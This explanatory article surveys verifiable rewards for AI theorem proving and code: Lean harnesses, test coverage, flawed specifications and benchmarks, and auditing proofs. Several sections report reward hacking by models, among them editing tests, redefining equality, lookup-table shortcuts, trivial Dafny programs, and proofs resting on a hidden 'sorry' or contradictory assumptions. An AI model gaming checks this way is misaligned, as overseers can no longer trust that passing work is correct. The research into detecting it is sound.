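Some proof attempts fail for reasons unrelated to mathematics. In *h1*, Moalla, Rammal and colleagues (2026) studied harnesses, the software that passes a model's attempts to the checker and returns the verdicts. In an older harness, AxProverBase, 42% of failed checks stopped at an invalid library import, before Lean reached the proof. The researchers' harness, h1, imports all of Mathlib in advance, lets the model make small edits to a file, and returns Lean's output after each edit. With the same model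 and spending limit, h1 solved 69 of 100 PutnamBench problems, compared with 18 for AxProverBase.

Even with better software, proof attempts can still hit Lean's time limit. On one open problem posed by Paul Erdős, all 16 attempts in h1 ended with Lean running out of time, while a more elaborate system from Google DeepMind found a proof.

### Proofs in ordinary language and models that grade them

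Training on Lean requires formal statements, a library with the right definitions and a model that can write Lean. The main alternative is to have one model write proofs in ordinary language and another grade them. DeepSeek took this approach with DeepSeekMath-V2, released in November 2025. It trained one model to find errors in proofs and used that model's grades as the reward for a second model that writes proofs.

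In July 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad with proofs in ordinary language, each solving five of the six problems. DeepSeekMath-V2 later scored nearly perfectly on the 2024 Putnam competition. *Seed-Prover 1.5* contrasts this score with AlphaProof's 56% on PutnamBench, where the problems are easier on average and AlphaProof used about 500 days of processor time on each. ByteDance's researchers ask whether formal proving is still worthwhile for language models. They think it is, mainly because Lean's verdict is reliable enough for a model to learn from on a large scale.

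A grader's reliability matters most on hard problems. Suppose a model proves a theorem correctly once in 100 attempts, and a grader accepts every correct proof but also 5% of the wrong ones. Out of 1,000 attempts, the grader would accept 10 correct proofs and about 50 wrong ones. About five out of six rewards would go to wrong proofs, and the model would learn to make the kinds of mistakes the grader misses. On a theorem that the model proves half the time, fewer than one in 20 of the same grader's rewards would go to wrong proofs. Grading several times or training a better grader reduces the problem, but the grader has to become more accurate as the theorems get harder.

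Graders can also judge things that Lean can't. Seed-Prover's sketch model writes lemmas without proving them, and Lean can confirm only that they would imply the theorem. A lemma that just restates the theorem would pass this check. ByteDance therefore rewards a sketch only if it has at least three lemmas, Lean accepts its structure, and a language model judges the lemmas true and the decomposition useful. The reward for the final proof still depends on Lean alone.

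The two approaches had similar success on the 2025 olympiad problems but took different amounts of time. ByteDance's first Seed-Prover also solved five of the six. Seed-Prover 1.5 matched that result with less computing power but still took 16.5 hours on one problem, longer than the students had for all six.

### General models in 2026

Some developers still train models specifically for Lean and describe how they do it. Mistral AI's July 2026 announcement, *Leanstral 1.5*, reports that its freely available model solves 587 of 672 PutnamBench problems and that the last of its three training stages was reinforcement learning. i-SCOOP, a technology website, describes two environments for that stage. In one, the model must prove or disprove a theorem and can revise its attempt after reading Lean's messages. In the other, it works as a coding agent.

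General-purpose models have since overtaken these specialized provers. According to the leaderboard entry in *Numina Fuse* (2026), a paper on translating mathematics into Lean, at least four systems had reported solving all 672 PutnamBench problems by September 30, 2026. In October, Moalla and colleagues reported the same result with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in h1. The model solved 670 problems in one run each and needed extra attempts for the other two, at an average cost of about $18 per problem.

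The change is even clearer on FATE-X, a set of 100 algebra problems at or beyond the level of PhD qualifying exams. Goedel-Prover-V2 solved none of them with 64 attempts per problem. Seed-Prover 1.5 solved 33 in December 2025, and Leanstral 1.5 solved 34 in July 2026. In October 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 90 in h1 with one run per problem.

In h1, Lean's verdicts guide the model through a single proof without changing its parameters. The model writes part of the proof, receives Lean's errors and continues. If the final check fails, it summarizes its findings so far and tries again. One successful run produced 1,123 such summaries.

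It is harder to establish whether Lean's verdicts also helped to train these models. Moalla and colleagues call most of the leading models black boxes and could not measure how much exposure to the benchmarks during training had raised their scores. They tested GPT-5.6 Sol on the 2026 olympiad, which took place after the model's release, and it proved all six problems in Lean. The model can't have memorized those solutions, but it may or may not have been trained on other theorems with Lean's verdict as the reward.

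## Unit tests and proofs compared as rewards for code, 2022 to 2026

Code can be checked with proofs as well as unit tests. When developers train models with either one, a program scores each attempt and nobody has to read it. But passing a unit test shows only that the code works on the inputs tried, while a proof covers every case in the statement proved. The closest thing to a unit test in mathematics is trying a conjecture on a few numbers. The formula n² + n + 41 gives a prime for every n from 0 to 39, so the claim that it always gives a prime would pass 40 tests in a row. It fails at n = 40, where the result is 1,681, or 41².

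### Passing tests as a reward

Le, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *CodeRL*, had a language model write programs for problems described in English. They ran each program on the problem's unit tests and gave it one of four rewards:

```
does not compile               −1.0
crashes during the tests       −0.6
fails at least one test        −0.3
passes every test              +1.0
```

A second network learned to predict which of these outcomes a program would have, and the researchers used its predictions to credit individual parts of the program. On APPS, a collection of programming problems, their models solved just over 2% of the problems with one attempt at each and over 20% with 1,000 attempts.

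The method needs problems that come with tests, and these were scarce. *Automatic Unit Test Data Generation and Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning for Code Synthesis* (2023) notes that tests are much harder to obtain than raw code and describes a way to generate them automatically. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty checkers, traces the term "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" to a training recipe called Tülu 3. It says the approach became popular through DeepSeek-R1, which combined such rewards with GRPO.

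Like Lean's verdicts, test results are automatic and normally come out the same each time for the same attempt. They also ignore style.

### What a hundred tests can miss

Suppose a program gives the wrong answer on 1% of inputs, and a tester picks 100 inputs at random. The program passes each test with probability 0.99, so it passes all of them with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37. The tester would need 299 random tests to bring that below 5%. The table gives the chance that a faulty program passes every test:

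| Inputs with wrong answers | 10 tests | 100 tests | 1,000 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 0.35 | 0.00003 | practically 0 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.90 | 0.37 | 0.00004 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.37 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.99999 | 0.9999 | 0.999 |

Good testers do better than this because they choose inputs where programmers often make mistakes, such as empty lists and very large numbers. But the calculation also assumes that the program doesn't depend on the choice of tests. A lookup table can pass any fixed set of tests, however large. For example, a program that is supposed to add 1 could store the answers for 3, 10 and 99 and return 0 for everything else. It would pass tests on those three numbers but be wrong on almost every other input.

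A proof that `inc n = n + 1` for every natural number n rules out the lookup table, because no such proof exists for it. The guarantee applies only to the inputs the statement covers. If the statement begins "for all n ≥ 1", the program can do anything at 0.

### Tests that accept wrong programs and reject right ones

Early code benchmarks had few tests per task. In *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023) expanded HumanEval, a set of 164 programming tasks, from an average of 9.6 tests per task to 764.1. They had ChatGPT write additional inputs, used a program to produce many variations of them, and took the correct outputs from a reference solution. Across 26 models, the largest drop in measured success rate was between 19.3% and 28.9%, depending on the number of attempts.

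One task was to return the elements that two lists share, sorted and without repeats. ChatGPT's program sorted them correctly, but its last step converted the result to a set, which doesn't preserve order. The program still passed all the original tests. The extended tests also changed the ranking of the models, putting two open models ahead of ChatGPT.

Weak tests clearly inflate scores, but whether they harm a model trained on them is less clear. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, compared pairs of training runs that differed only in their tests. One run used the original tests from the MBPP benchmark, about three per task, and the other used about 105 newer tests per task. The weak tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 percentage points, but on tasks held back from training, the run with the stronger tests ended only 0.20 points ahead.

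Zhang also examined the 2,821 programs that the weak tests had rewarded and the stronger tests rejected, and confirmed that about 48% were wrong. The untrained models already made the same mistakes, and the share of such programs did not grow during training, so rewarding these mistakes had not taught the models to look for more. The models were small, with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and 400 training steps may be too few for them to learn to exploit a test.

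Tests can also reject correct programs. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks from real Python projects. In each task, a model reads a bug report or request and has to change the code. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and the audit found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5%, the tests required specific implementation details, such as a function name that the task never mentioned. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the task hadn't asked for.

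OpenAI had chosen tasks that were hard for its model, so the full benchmark is probably less flawed than this sample. Still, the 82 flawed tasks (59.4% of 138) make up 16% of the full benchmark. OpenAI also found that leading models could reproduce some solutions from memory, and it stopped reporting scores on the benchmark.

The same benchmark's tests also accept some incorrect solutions. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit in which, for 28.5% of the sampled tasks, an automated attacker found an incorrect solution that passed the tests. Repairing the tests is hard to automate. When a language model wrote new ones, 61.9% were defective and rejected the reference solution. Proofs avoid at least the problem with function names, because Lean accepts any valid proof of a statement, whatever lemmas it uses and whatever they are called.

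### Models that exploit their tests

Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, measured how often models pass tests by cheating. They altered tests to contradict the task description, for instance by expecting a function that recognizes primes to reject 7, and told the models to follow the description and not change the tests. A program that follows the description fails the altered tests, so a model can pass them only by cheating.

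GPT-5 passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks in which one expected value had been altered. It passed 54% when two tests contradicted each other, which no ordinary program can satisfy. On short, self-contained programming problems with one altered value, it passed only 2.9%. The models cheated in four ways:

- They edited the tests.
- They redefined equality, so that a comparison with the expected value always succeeded.
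- They kept a record of earlier calls and gave different answers to the same question.
- They recognized the tested input and treated it as a special case, which amounts to a lookup table with one entry.

On short problems with contradictory tests, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time under a looser prompt and 1% of the time under one that told it to stop and report faulty tests. Hiding the tests reduced cheating almost to zero, but the models then solved fewer of the ordinary SWE-bench tasks. Letting GPT-5 hand a task back to a person lowered its cheating rate on SWE-bench tasks with contradictory tests from 54% to 9%.

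These figures come from finished models in a setup designed to invite cheating, so they don't show whether training on tests taught the models to cheat. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse et al., 2026) gives more direct evidence, though from logic puzzles instead of code. In each puzzle, a model sees descriptions of trains going east or west and must find the rule for their direction, such as "trains with a red car go east". A simple checker confirms only that the answer gives the right direction for the trains shown, so a model can pass by listing the eastbound trains by name, which is again a lookup table.

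The researchers exposed this shortcut by renaming the trains, since a real rule still works with new names but a list of the old names doesn't. GPT-5 used the shortcut on four of 1,000 puzzles, while the much smaller GPT-5 nano used it on 368. Models that the researchers believed had not been trained with verifiable rewards never used it. That comparison is weak, because OpenAI doesn't publish its training methods and two of the three Olmo models, which are known to have had such training, didn't use the shortcut either.

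Their controlled experiment is more convincing. They trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter model for about 500 steps, one with the simple checker and one with the checker that renames the trains. In the run with the simple checker, the two checkers' scores separated at around step 250, and the gap eventually reached about 3.5 points out of 10. The gap stayed near zero in the run with the renaming checker.

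Gupta and Joshi conclude that how often a checker makes errors matters less than whether the model can learn to trigger them. In one study they cite, reversing the rewards for 40% of the questions lowered a model's final score on a mathematics benchmark only from 75.85% to 72.02%. In another, a checker that wrongly rewarded answers containing the keyword "python" reduced the model's success rate from 85.6% to 0.6%. Zhang's result also fits this conclusion, because the small models never learned to trigger the weak tests' errors.

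### The specification of a sorting program

In verified programming, the model writes a program together with a proof that the program meets a specification. Under the Curry-Howard correspondence, the specification can be the program's type. Here is a first attempt at a type for a program that sorts lists of natural numbers, in Lean's notation:

```
sort : (xs : List Nat) → { ys : List Nat // Sorted ys }
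```

The part in braces is the type of a list `ys` paired with a proof that `ys` is sorted. The type checker ensures that a program of this type returns a sorted list for every input list. But the program could return the empty list each time. An empty list has no two elements in the wrong order, so the proof that it is sorted is trivial.

The obvious repairs don't all work. The table shows how a program could meet each specification, with its output for the list [3, 1, 3]:

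| The output must be | A program that qualifies | Output |
|---|---|---|
| sorted | always return the empty list | [] |
| sorted, with the same length as the input | replace every number with 0 | [0, 0, 0] |
| sorted, with the same values as the input | sort and drop repeats | [1, 3] |
| sorted, and a rearrangement of the input | sort | [1, 3, 3] |

A rearrangement contains each number exactly as many times as the input does. The complete type is therefore:

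```
sort : (xs : List Nat) → { ys : List Nat // Sorted ys ∧ Perm ys xs }
```

`Perm ys xs` is the proposition that `ys` is a rearrangement of `xs`. A list of natural numbers has only one sorted rearrangement, so all programs of this type return the same results, but they can differ enormously in speed. A program could try every rearrangement until it finds a sorted one, and a list of 20 different numbers has about 2.4 quintillion of them.

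A single unit test checking that [3, 1, 3] sorts to [1, 3, 3] would have rejected all three bad programs. A proof establishes that a program meets its specification on every input, but the specification itself can be too weak, which a few tests can reveal.

Verified programming doesn't depend on treating specifications as types. Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, translates a program and its specification into logical formulas and gives them to an automatic solver. *SpecRL* (2026) includes a Dafny program that finds the largest number in an array, with this specification:

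```
method Max(a: array<nat>) returns (m: int)
  requires a.Length > 0
  ensures forall k :: 0 <= k < a.Length ==> m >= a[k]
```

The `requires` line limits the guarantee to arrays that aren't empty, and the `ensures` lines require only that the result, `m`, be at least as large as every element. A program that added up all the elements would also qualify, returning 6 for 3, 1 and 2. The specification also has to require that `m` be one of the elements. *SpecRL* uses tests to reward a model for writing more complete specifications.

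One-sided requirements like this one can teach a model the wrong behavior. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, trained a model to explain why a security policy had allowed or blocked a request. One of their checkers rewarded the model for citing enough facts to justify the decision but did not penalize irrelevant ones, so the model learned to pad its explanations. Its score from that checker reached 0.940, while an exact measure of quality fell from 0.731 to 0.667.

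### Training models to write verified programs

Reinforcement learning with program verifiers is still "newer and thinner" than related work, according to *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026). One of the more detailed accounts is Tan's MIT master's thesis, *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026). Tan gave a 7-billion-parameter model programming tasks with Dafny specifications. The reward was 1 if Dafny verified the program, 0.1 if the program only compiled, and 0 otherwise. The model also got 0 if it changed the specification or turned off verification.

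Over 430 training steps, the average reward on 265 held-out tasks rose from 0.022 to 0.581. Tan then read some of the programs and found shortcuts. One task was to solve a puzzle about packing cowbells into boxes, but its specification required only `result >= 0`, and the model's program returned 0. In another task, the specification contained a function that calculated the answer, and the model's program just called it. Dafny correctly accepted both programs, because they met their specifications. Tan examined only five tasks closely, so it isn't known how much of the improvement came from shortcuts like these.

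Tan next had Claude Opus 4.5 rate each task in a larger collection for difficulty, for how well its specification matched the English description, and for how much of the solution it gave away. Of 2,334 tasks, 1,149 passed. A new run on these tasks reached an average held-out reward of only 0.247 and then fell to 0.097. Training worked better when the model could read Dafny's error messages and try up to four times. A program verified on the first attempt earned 1, and each further attempt multiplied the reward by 0.75, so success on the third earned about 0.56. This raised the share of verified programs from 9.7% to 31.1%.

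In Lean, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Goedel-Code-Prover*, studied the task of proving that an existing program is correct. A precondition P describes the allowed inputs, and a postcondition Q describes the required result of the program C:

```
for all x, P(x) → Q(x, C(x))
```

In their example, the program must return the one number that appears only once in a list where every other number appears twice. Given [4, 2, 4], it should return 2.

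The 8-billion-parameter model first breaks the theorem into lemmas, then proves each one separately. The lemmas earn a reward only if Lean confirms that they imply the theorem and a random tester finds no counterexample to any of them. The size of the reward depends on how much simpler the lemmas are than the theorem, measured by counting logical and programming operations. In one example, the theorem has 18 operations and the two lemmas have 7 and 8, so the reward is at most 1 − 8/18, or about 0.56.

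Random testing is useful here because a false lemma can imply anything, and a prover could waste hours on it. The tester refuted at least one lemma in 32% to 46% of the runs, depending on the benchmark.

The system proved 62.0% of 427 tasks from three benchmarks. The best earlier prover proved 23.8% with 128 attempts per task, although the two had different amounts of computing power. Most of the improvement came from the search and from training on examples written by larger models. Reinforcement learning added 1.1 to 3.2 percentage points on one of the benchmarks.

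For another 47 tasks, the random tester found an input on which the program did not meet its specification, so no proof search could have succeeded. In 24 of these tasks, GPT-5.2 had written the program and the researchers had checked it by hand.

General-purpose models do well at verified programming, as they do in mathematics. Yao gave GPT-5.4 423 specifications in Lean and asked for both the programs and the proofs. With up to 50 model calls per task and a tool for searching Mathlib, the model succeeded on 95.0% of them.

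### What specifications and proofs cost

Proofs about programs are long. Tan reports that published projects often need three to ten lines of proof for each line of code. Li and colleagues' proofs averaged between 130 and 167 lines on the three benchmarks, and the longest had 680, although many of the programs were introductory exercises. They point out that models have little to learn from, because textbooks explain how to prove mathematical theorems but hardly any explain how to prove programs correct. Each program also defines its own functions, and no library has lemmas about them.

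This makes the reward harder to earn. A model that writes a correct program but can't prove it correct gets no credit, whereas a unit test would reward the program immediately. In Tan's first experiment, the untrained model's average reward was 0.022, even with partial credit for programs that compiled.

Good specifications are also scarce. About half of the Dafny tasks failed Tan's filter, although they were intended for verification. Li and colleagues' system starts from a program and a specification already written in Lean and handles one procedure at a time, but real software consists of many procedures that depend on each other.

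For much of this software, nobody has agreed on a complete specification. One SWE-bench task in OpenAI's audit concerns a tool that draws diagrams of Python programs. A user wants the diagrams to include type annotations, and gives "something like" `a : String` as the expected output. A developer can turn this request into a test by choosing one program and writing down what its diagram should contain. A formal specification would have to define the correct diagram for every Python program, which the user's request doesn't do.

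Verification has therefore been most common where mistakes can do serious damage and the requirements are stable, as in compilers, cryptography and access control. Even there, developers use tests alongside proofs. Tan describes how Amazon's cloud division verified Cedar, a language for rules about who may access what. Cedar's developers wrote a specification in Lean, but the program that customers use is written in Rust, so they test it extensively against the Lean version.

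## Correct proofs of wrong statements and faulty harnesses, 2025 to 2026

The statement of a theorem can be wrong, just as the specification of a program can. A reward can also be wrong because of a fault in the harness that connects the model to the checker. Lean's kernel makes no mistake in either case. Since 2025, researchers have found many such errors in published benchmarks and in the results of well-known provers.

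### Statements that mean something else

Fermat's Last Theorem states that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives a short Lean version in the Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026):

```
∀ a b c n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n
```

Lean accepts this as a well-formed proposition, but it is false because Lean's natural numbers start at 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. A correct version must require a, b and c to be positive. The kernel would reject every attempt to prove Buzzard's version, so a model given it as a training problem could never earn a reward for proving it.

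Lean's arithmetic has other traps. A Lean function returns a value for every input of the right type, so subtraction on the natural numbers returns 0 when the true answer is negative, as in 2 − 3 = 0. Dividing by zero also gives 0, as does taking the square root of a negative number. Division on the natural numbers drops the remainder, so 1/2 = 0. These conventions don't make Lean inconsistent, because its theorems about division include the conditions they need. For example, using the theorem that (a / b) · b = a for real numbers requires a proof that b ≠ 0.

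De Bruijn's `log` avoided this problem by requiring a proof that its argument was positive. Mathlib's division takes only two numbers, which is more convenient, but an author who forgets to exclude zero gets no warning.

Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, collected examples of what can go wrong. In both of these, the author used natural numbers throughout:

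| Problem | Correct answer | What happens in Lean |
|---|---|---|
| If P = t² − 12t + 180 and t is between 1 and 6, when is P = 160? | t = 2 | t² − 12t is always 0, so P is always 180 |
| What is the smallest whole number n with 1/2 < n/9? | 5 | 1/2 is 0, and n/9 is 0 until n reaches 9, so the answer is 9 |

The formal statements contain the correct answers, 2 and 5, so both statements are false and nobody can prove them. The conventions can also make a false claim provable. For example, Lean defines 1/0 as 0, so x = 0 satisfies 1/x = 0, an equation with no solution in ordinary mathematics.

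An olympiad problem in the benchmark CombiBench had a subtler fault. It concerns an infinite repeating sequence of letters whose smallest period is N, and the formal version expressed this by assuming that no number below N is a period. But shifting a sequence by 0 places leaves it unchanged, so 0 counts as a period in Lean, as `rfl` proves. The assumption was therefore contradictory, and any conclusion could be proved from it. A model used this contradiction to prove the theorem in a few lines without solving the intended problem. The proof was valid, so the kernel accepted it. CombiBench's developers have since corrected the statement.

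### An audit of five benchmarks

Ammanamanchi and colleagues wrote programs that search formal statements for such faults. When one of these checkers finds a division a / b, for instance, it tries to prove b ≠ 0 from the statement's assumptions, and it reports a finding only if it fails. Other checkers look for counterexamples among small numbers, for contradictory assumptions and for axioms in the benchmark's files. The researchers ran them on 13 released versions of five benchmarks:

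| Benchmark | Versions | Problems, counting every version | Findings | Certified defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FormalMath | 2 | 5,985 | 3,463 | 147 |
| miniF2F | 7 | 3,166 | 773 | 36 |
| ProofNet | 2 | 742 | 149 | 6 |
| ProverBench | 1 | 325 | 370 | 208 |
| CombiBench | 1 | 100 | 78 | 1 |
| Total | 13 | 10,318 | 4,833 | 398 |

A certified defect is one that a program can confirm, for example by checking a counterexample. ProverBench accounts for more than half of the certified defects, mainly because its files declare facts as axioms, which a prover could cite without proving them.

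These figures are not error rates, because the audit counts many faults several times. The seven versions of miniF2F share most of their problems, and two contain exactly the same formal statements. One statement can also trigger several checkers. Most findings are only warnings, and when the researchers examined 55 of the warnings for ProverBench by hand, 42 pointed to real problems.

Faulty statements can raise or lower a prover's score. In one test, researchers corrected 20 problems with certified defects by hand. Two provers had solved none of the original versions, which were impossible to prove. On the corrected versions, DeepSeek-Prover-V2's 7-billion-parameter model solved three and an 8-billion-parameter Kimina-Prover solved two. Other translations are too easy. One olympiad problem asks for a proof of an inequality and for the cases where the two sides are equal, but several versions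 of miniF2F include only the inequality. Provers scored lower on a corrected edition of ProofNet than on the original because the corrections restored missing requirements. The two kinds of error can partly cancel out in a benchmark's overall score, so a plausible score doesn't show that the statements are right.

The checkers can't verify that a statement matches its source. Language models can be used to look for mismatches, but they raise many false alarms. On 92 problems with existing labels, GPT-5.2 found 91% of the errors, but only 24% of its reports were correct. Provers sometimes expose a wrong statement. Aristotle, a system from the company Harmonic, found a trivial proof of a version of Paul Erdős's Problem 124 that was weaker than Erdős had intended. Nobody had noticed the difference before then.

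### Unfinished proofs that passed as complete

Lean's `apply?` tactic searches the library, suggests lemmas and fills the gap in the proof with a hidden `sorry` so that the author can continue. Lean should then warn that the proof is incomplete. In versions before 4.20.0, however, a certain kind of error involving universes could stop Lean before it sent the theorem to the kernel or issued the warning. Lean didn't report the error either, so a harness that looked only for errors and warnings would count the proof as a success even though the kernel had never checked it.

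According to Ammanamanchi and colleagues, at least three proofs from DeepSeek-Prover-V2 relied on this fault. Two of them were for PutnamBench problems, probably the two that Lin and colleagues left out of the system's total. One of these problems concerns an n × n table of 1s and −1s with mutually orthogonal rows. If some a rows and b columns intersect only in 1s, one has to show that ab ≤ n. The core of the model's proof, slightly simplified, was:

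```
a * b  =  Cardinal.toNat (a * b)
       ≤  Cardinal.toNat n           by apply?
       =  n
```

A cardinal is the size of a possibly infinite set, and `Cardinal.toNat` converts it to a natural number. The first and last lines only convert ab and n back and forth. The middle line contains the whole problem, and the model's proof of it is `apply?`. The conversion to cardinals caused the universe error that hid this gap.

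Kripner, Šustr and Straka (2025) suggest in *LeanTree* that the model may have learned this trick during training. Under the heading of skills discovered through reinforcement learning, Ren and colleagues had reported that their 7-billion-parameter model could solve some problems that the 671-billion-parameter one couldn't. Those problems involved cardinals.

Kripner and colleagues also found a fault in their own harness. They sent tactics to Lean through a program called the Lean REPL, which at the time did not have the kernel check the terms the tactics built. The REPL accepted 12 wrong proofs that their prover found for miniF2F problems, but Lean itself rejected them.

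The REPL's developers responded by checking the whole proof after every tactic, but this made the program reject some correct proofs. When a search works on two branches of a proof separately, the other branch is still unfinished each time one is checked, so the check fails even when both are correct. *LeanTree* avoids this by checking only the part of the term that each tactic adds.

A harness can also reject good proofs because it uses a newer version of Lean and Mathlib. *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (Vamshi and Yang, 2026) cites a measurement in which Goedel-Prover-V2's score on miniF2F fell from 90% to 80% after such an upgrade, with the same model.

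### Checking the axioms of every accepted proof

Vamshi and Yang compared two ways of using existing provers without training them further. In plain sampling, the model writes many complete proofs independently. In their tree search, it first proposes plans in ordinary language, and the search makes more attempts at plans that look promising. A plan's score depended partly on the share of its proofs that the harness accepted. The harness accepted any proof that compiled and passed its scan for `sorry`.

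They then added `#print axioms` to every accepted proof and removed those that depended on `sorryAx`, the axiom behind `sorry`. For DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter prover on the 659 problems of PutnamBench, the results changed considerably:

| Method | Attempts per problem | Solved before the audit | Solved after the audit | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 32 | 13 | 9 | 4 |
| Plain sampling | 128 | 18 | 10 | 8 |
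| Tree search | 32 | 27 | 16 | 11 |
| Tree search | 128 | 44 | 25 | 19 |

In one of the removed proofs, the model tried several ordinary tactics for the difficult step and fell back on `apply?` if they failed. Lean stored this theorem, so `#print axioms` revealed the gap. In the proof with cardinals, Lean had stored no theorem, so the command would have reported an unknown name. A harness can detect both faults by running `#print axioms` on the finished theorem by name instead of searching the source text for `sorry`.

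In tree search, a false success raises the score of the plan that produced it. Vamshi and Yang say the search could increase the number of false proofs from a model that already produces them, but they don't attribute the counts in the table to the search. They ran each PutnamBench setting only once, and tree search also found more valid proofs. With 128 attempts, the audit removed 44% of the successes from plain sampling and 43% of those from tree search. Tree search therefore still scores higher after the audit, but both methods' scores fall by almost half.

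Vamshi and Yang used Lean 4.15.0, which still had the fault. They checked two other provers, Goedel-Prover-V2 and Kimina-Prover, in the same way on four benchmarks and found no accepted proof that depended on `sorryAx`. They caution that the audit covers only the axioms that Lean reports, so it can't reveal a wrong statement, for instance. The model's proof of the CombiBench problem with contradictory assumptions would pass because it has no gaps.

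### Buzzard's four questions

Buzzard wrote his November 2026 post for readers who see the claim that somebody has checked a proof in Lean, especially if an AI system wrote the code. He proposes four questions, whose wording Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* also quotes:

1. Does the formal statement match the informal one?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does it prove the theorem as stated?
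4. Does it exploit a bug in Lean's kernel?

Buzzard's main example is the collection of 722 manuscripts that OpenAI released in October 2026. Of the 290 theorems that come with Lean code, about 38 fail the first question because the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem from 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean file is only Corollary 5.4 of the paper. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise, and Buzzard's impression is that it published the collection before some formal versions were complete. For many of the other papers, nobody has yet worked through all four questions, though he has no reason to expect failures.

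Even when the formal statement is right, Lean may have checked a different argument from the one in the paper. In *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) asked GPT-6 Astra to translate into Lean a wrong proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1. The proof incorrectly factored the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is negative at x = 0. The model instead wrote a correct proof with the right factors, (x + 1)(x − 1)². The Lean proof shows that the theorem is true, but not that the original argument works.

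Bastounis and colleagues found a similar mismatch in OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids, can break down in finite time. One lemma in the paper bounds the first m derivatives of a function using m + 4 derivatives of another. The closest result in the Lean code needs m + 5, so it is weaker. Bastounis and colleagues don't claim that the paper's lemma is wrong, and the formal proof establishes the main theorem either way. But Lean hasn't checked the stronger lemma, so a mathematician who wants to use it can't rely on the formal proof. The mismatch hardly matters for a training reward, unless the purpose is to teach the model to write correct proofs in ordinary language.

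### When the definitions fill thousands of lines

An expert can answer Buzzard's first question for Fermat's Last Theorem by reading one line, but other theorems rely on long definitions. Mathlib lacks several concepts needed to state the Hodge conjecture, an open problem in geometry, and a proposed Lean statement of it depends on more than 10,000 lines of additional code.

In October 2026, the company Axiom released a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups. These groups are the building blocks of all finite groups, which describe symmetries such as the 24 rotations of a cube. The original proof fills about 15,000 pages across more than 500 articles. According to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), dozens of AI agents under human direction wrote some 43.1 million lines of Lean in 24 days. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues report in *The Classification of Finite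 Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* that the project also found a problem in a published argument for one part of the classification and had to use a different argument.

By the classification theorem, every finite simple group belongs to one of several infinite families or is one of 26 exceptions, the sporadic groups. Stating this in Lean requires defining every family and every sporadic group. Buzzard counts around 5,600 lines of essential definitions, in an AI-written library, and has met nobody who claims to have checked those of the sporadic groups carefully. He considers the proof by far the strongest evidence that the Lean statement is right.

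A proof of the classification of finite simple groups is evidence that the definitions in its statement are correct. If the definition of one sporadic group described some other group, the real one would be missing from the list, so the claim that the list is complete would be false and would have no proof. But the theorem could still be proved if a definition accidentally covered extra groups, because every finite simple group would still be on the list. The extra groups would only make the proof easier. The Hodge conjecture's definitions don't have even this support, because nobody has proved the conjecture.

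Another way to test a definition is to prove known facts about it. *A constructive ATLAS of finite simple groups in Lean* (Höhn, 2026) constructs 15 of the sporadic groups and proves that they are simple and have the right number of elements. These are Höhn's own constructions, so they don't directly test Axiom's definitions. A Lean proof that the two sets of definitions describe the same groups would extend Höhn's results to Axiom's definitions.

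### Compiling the code and checking its axioms

The second question can be hard to answer. When Buzzard tried to compile Anthropic's 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory. He told Anthropic that he couldn't vouch for the proof until he had seen it compile, and the company gave him access to a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. He also isolates AI-written code from the rest of his computer, because a Lean file can run other programs while it compiles and could in principle delete his files.

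Answers to the second and third questions can change with a new version of Lean. Artificial Wasteland, a website whose text AI models write, applied Buzzard's questions to its own 26 Lean files. Two files no longer compiled. Eight theorems in other files now depended on `Classical.choice`, although nobody had edited them, because the latest version of Lean proved a routine fact differently. The theorems were still true, but the site had stated that they didn't use that axiom. The check also found 13 statements on the site's pages that were stronger than what the files proved.

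Lean now has a command that rechecks a project with several kernels (de Moura, 2026, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*).

### How comparator checks a submission

A program can answer the third question automatically once a person has settled the first. Lean's developers wrote one, called comparator, originally for competitions in which AI systems submit proofs. Lean's manual recommends it for any proof that might be malicious, including any AI-generated proof that nobody has reviewed.

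Comparator needs two files. The person who sets the problem writes a challenge file, which contains the theorem with `sorry` in place of a proof. The prover writes a solution file with the same theorem and a real proof. According to the documentation in Lean's *Comparator*, the tool then takes these steps:

1. It compiles the challenge file in a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits what the code can do to the rest of the computer.
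2. It exports the resulting definitions and theorems to a simple format that other programs can read.
3. It compiles and exports the solution file in the same way.
4. It confirms that the theorem's statement, and every definition that the statement uses, is the same in both files.
5. It confirms that the proof uses only permitted axioms, normally the three standard ones.
6. It sends the exported solution through Lean's kernel again, and through a second kernel if the user asks for one.

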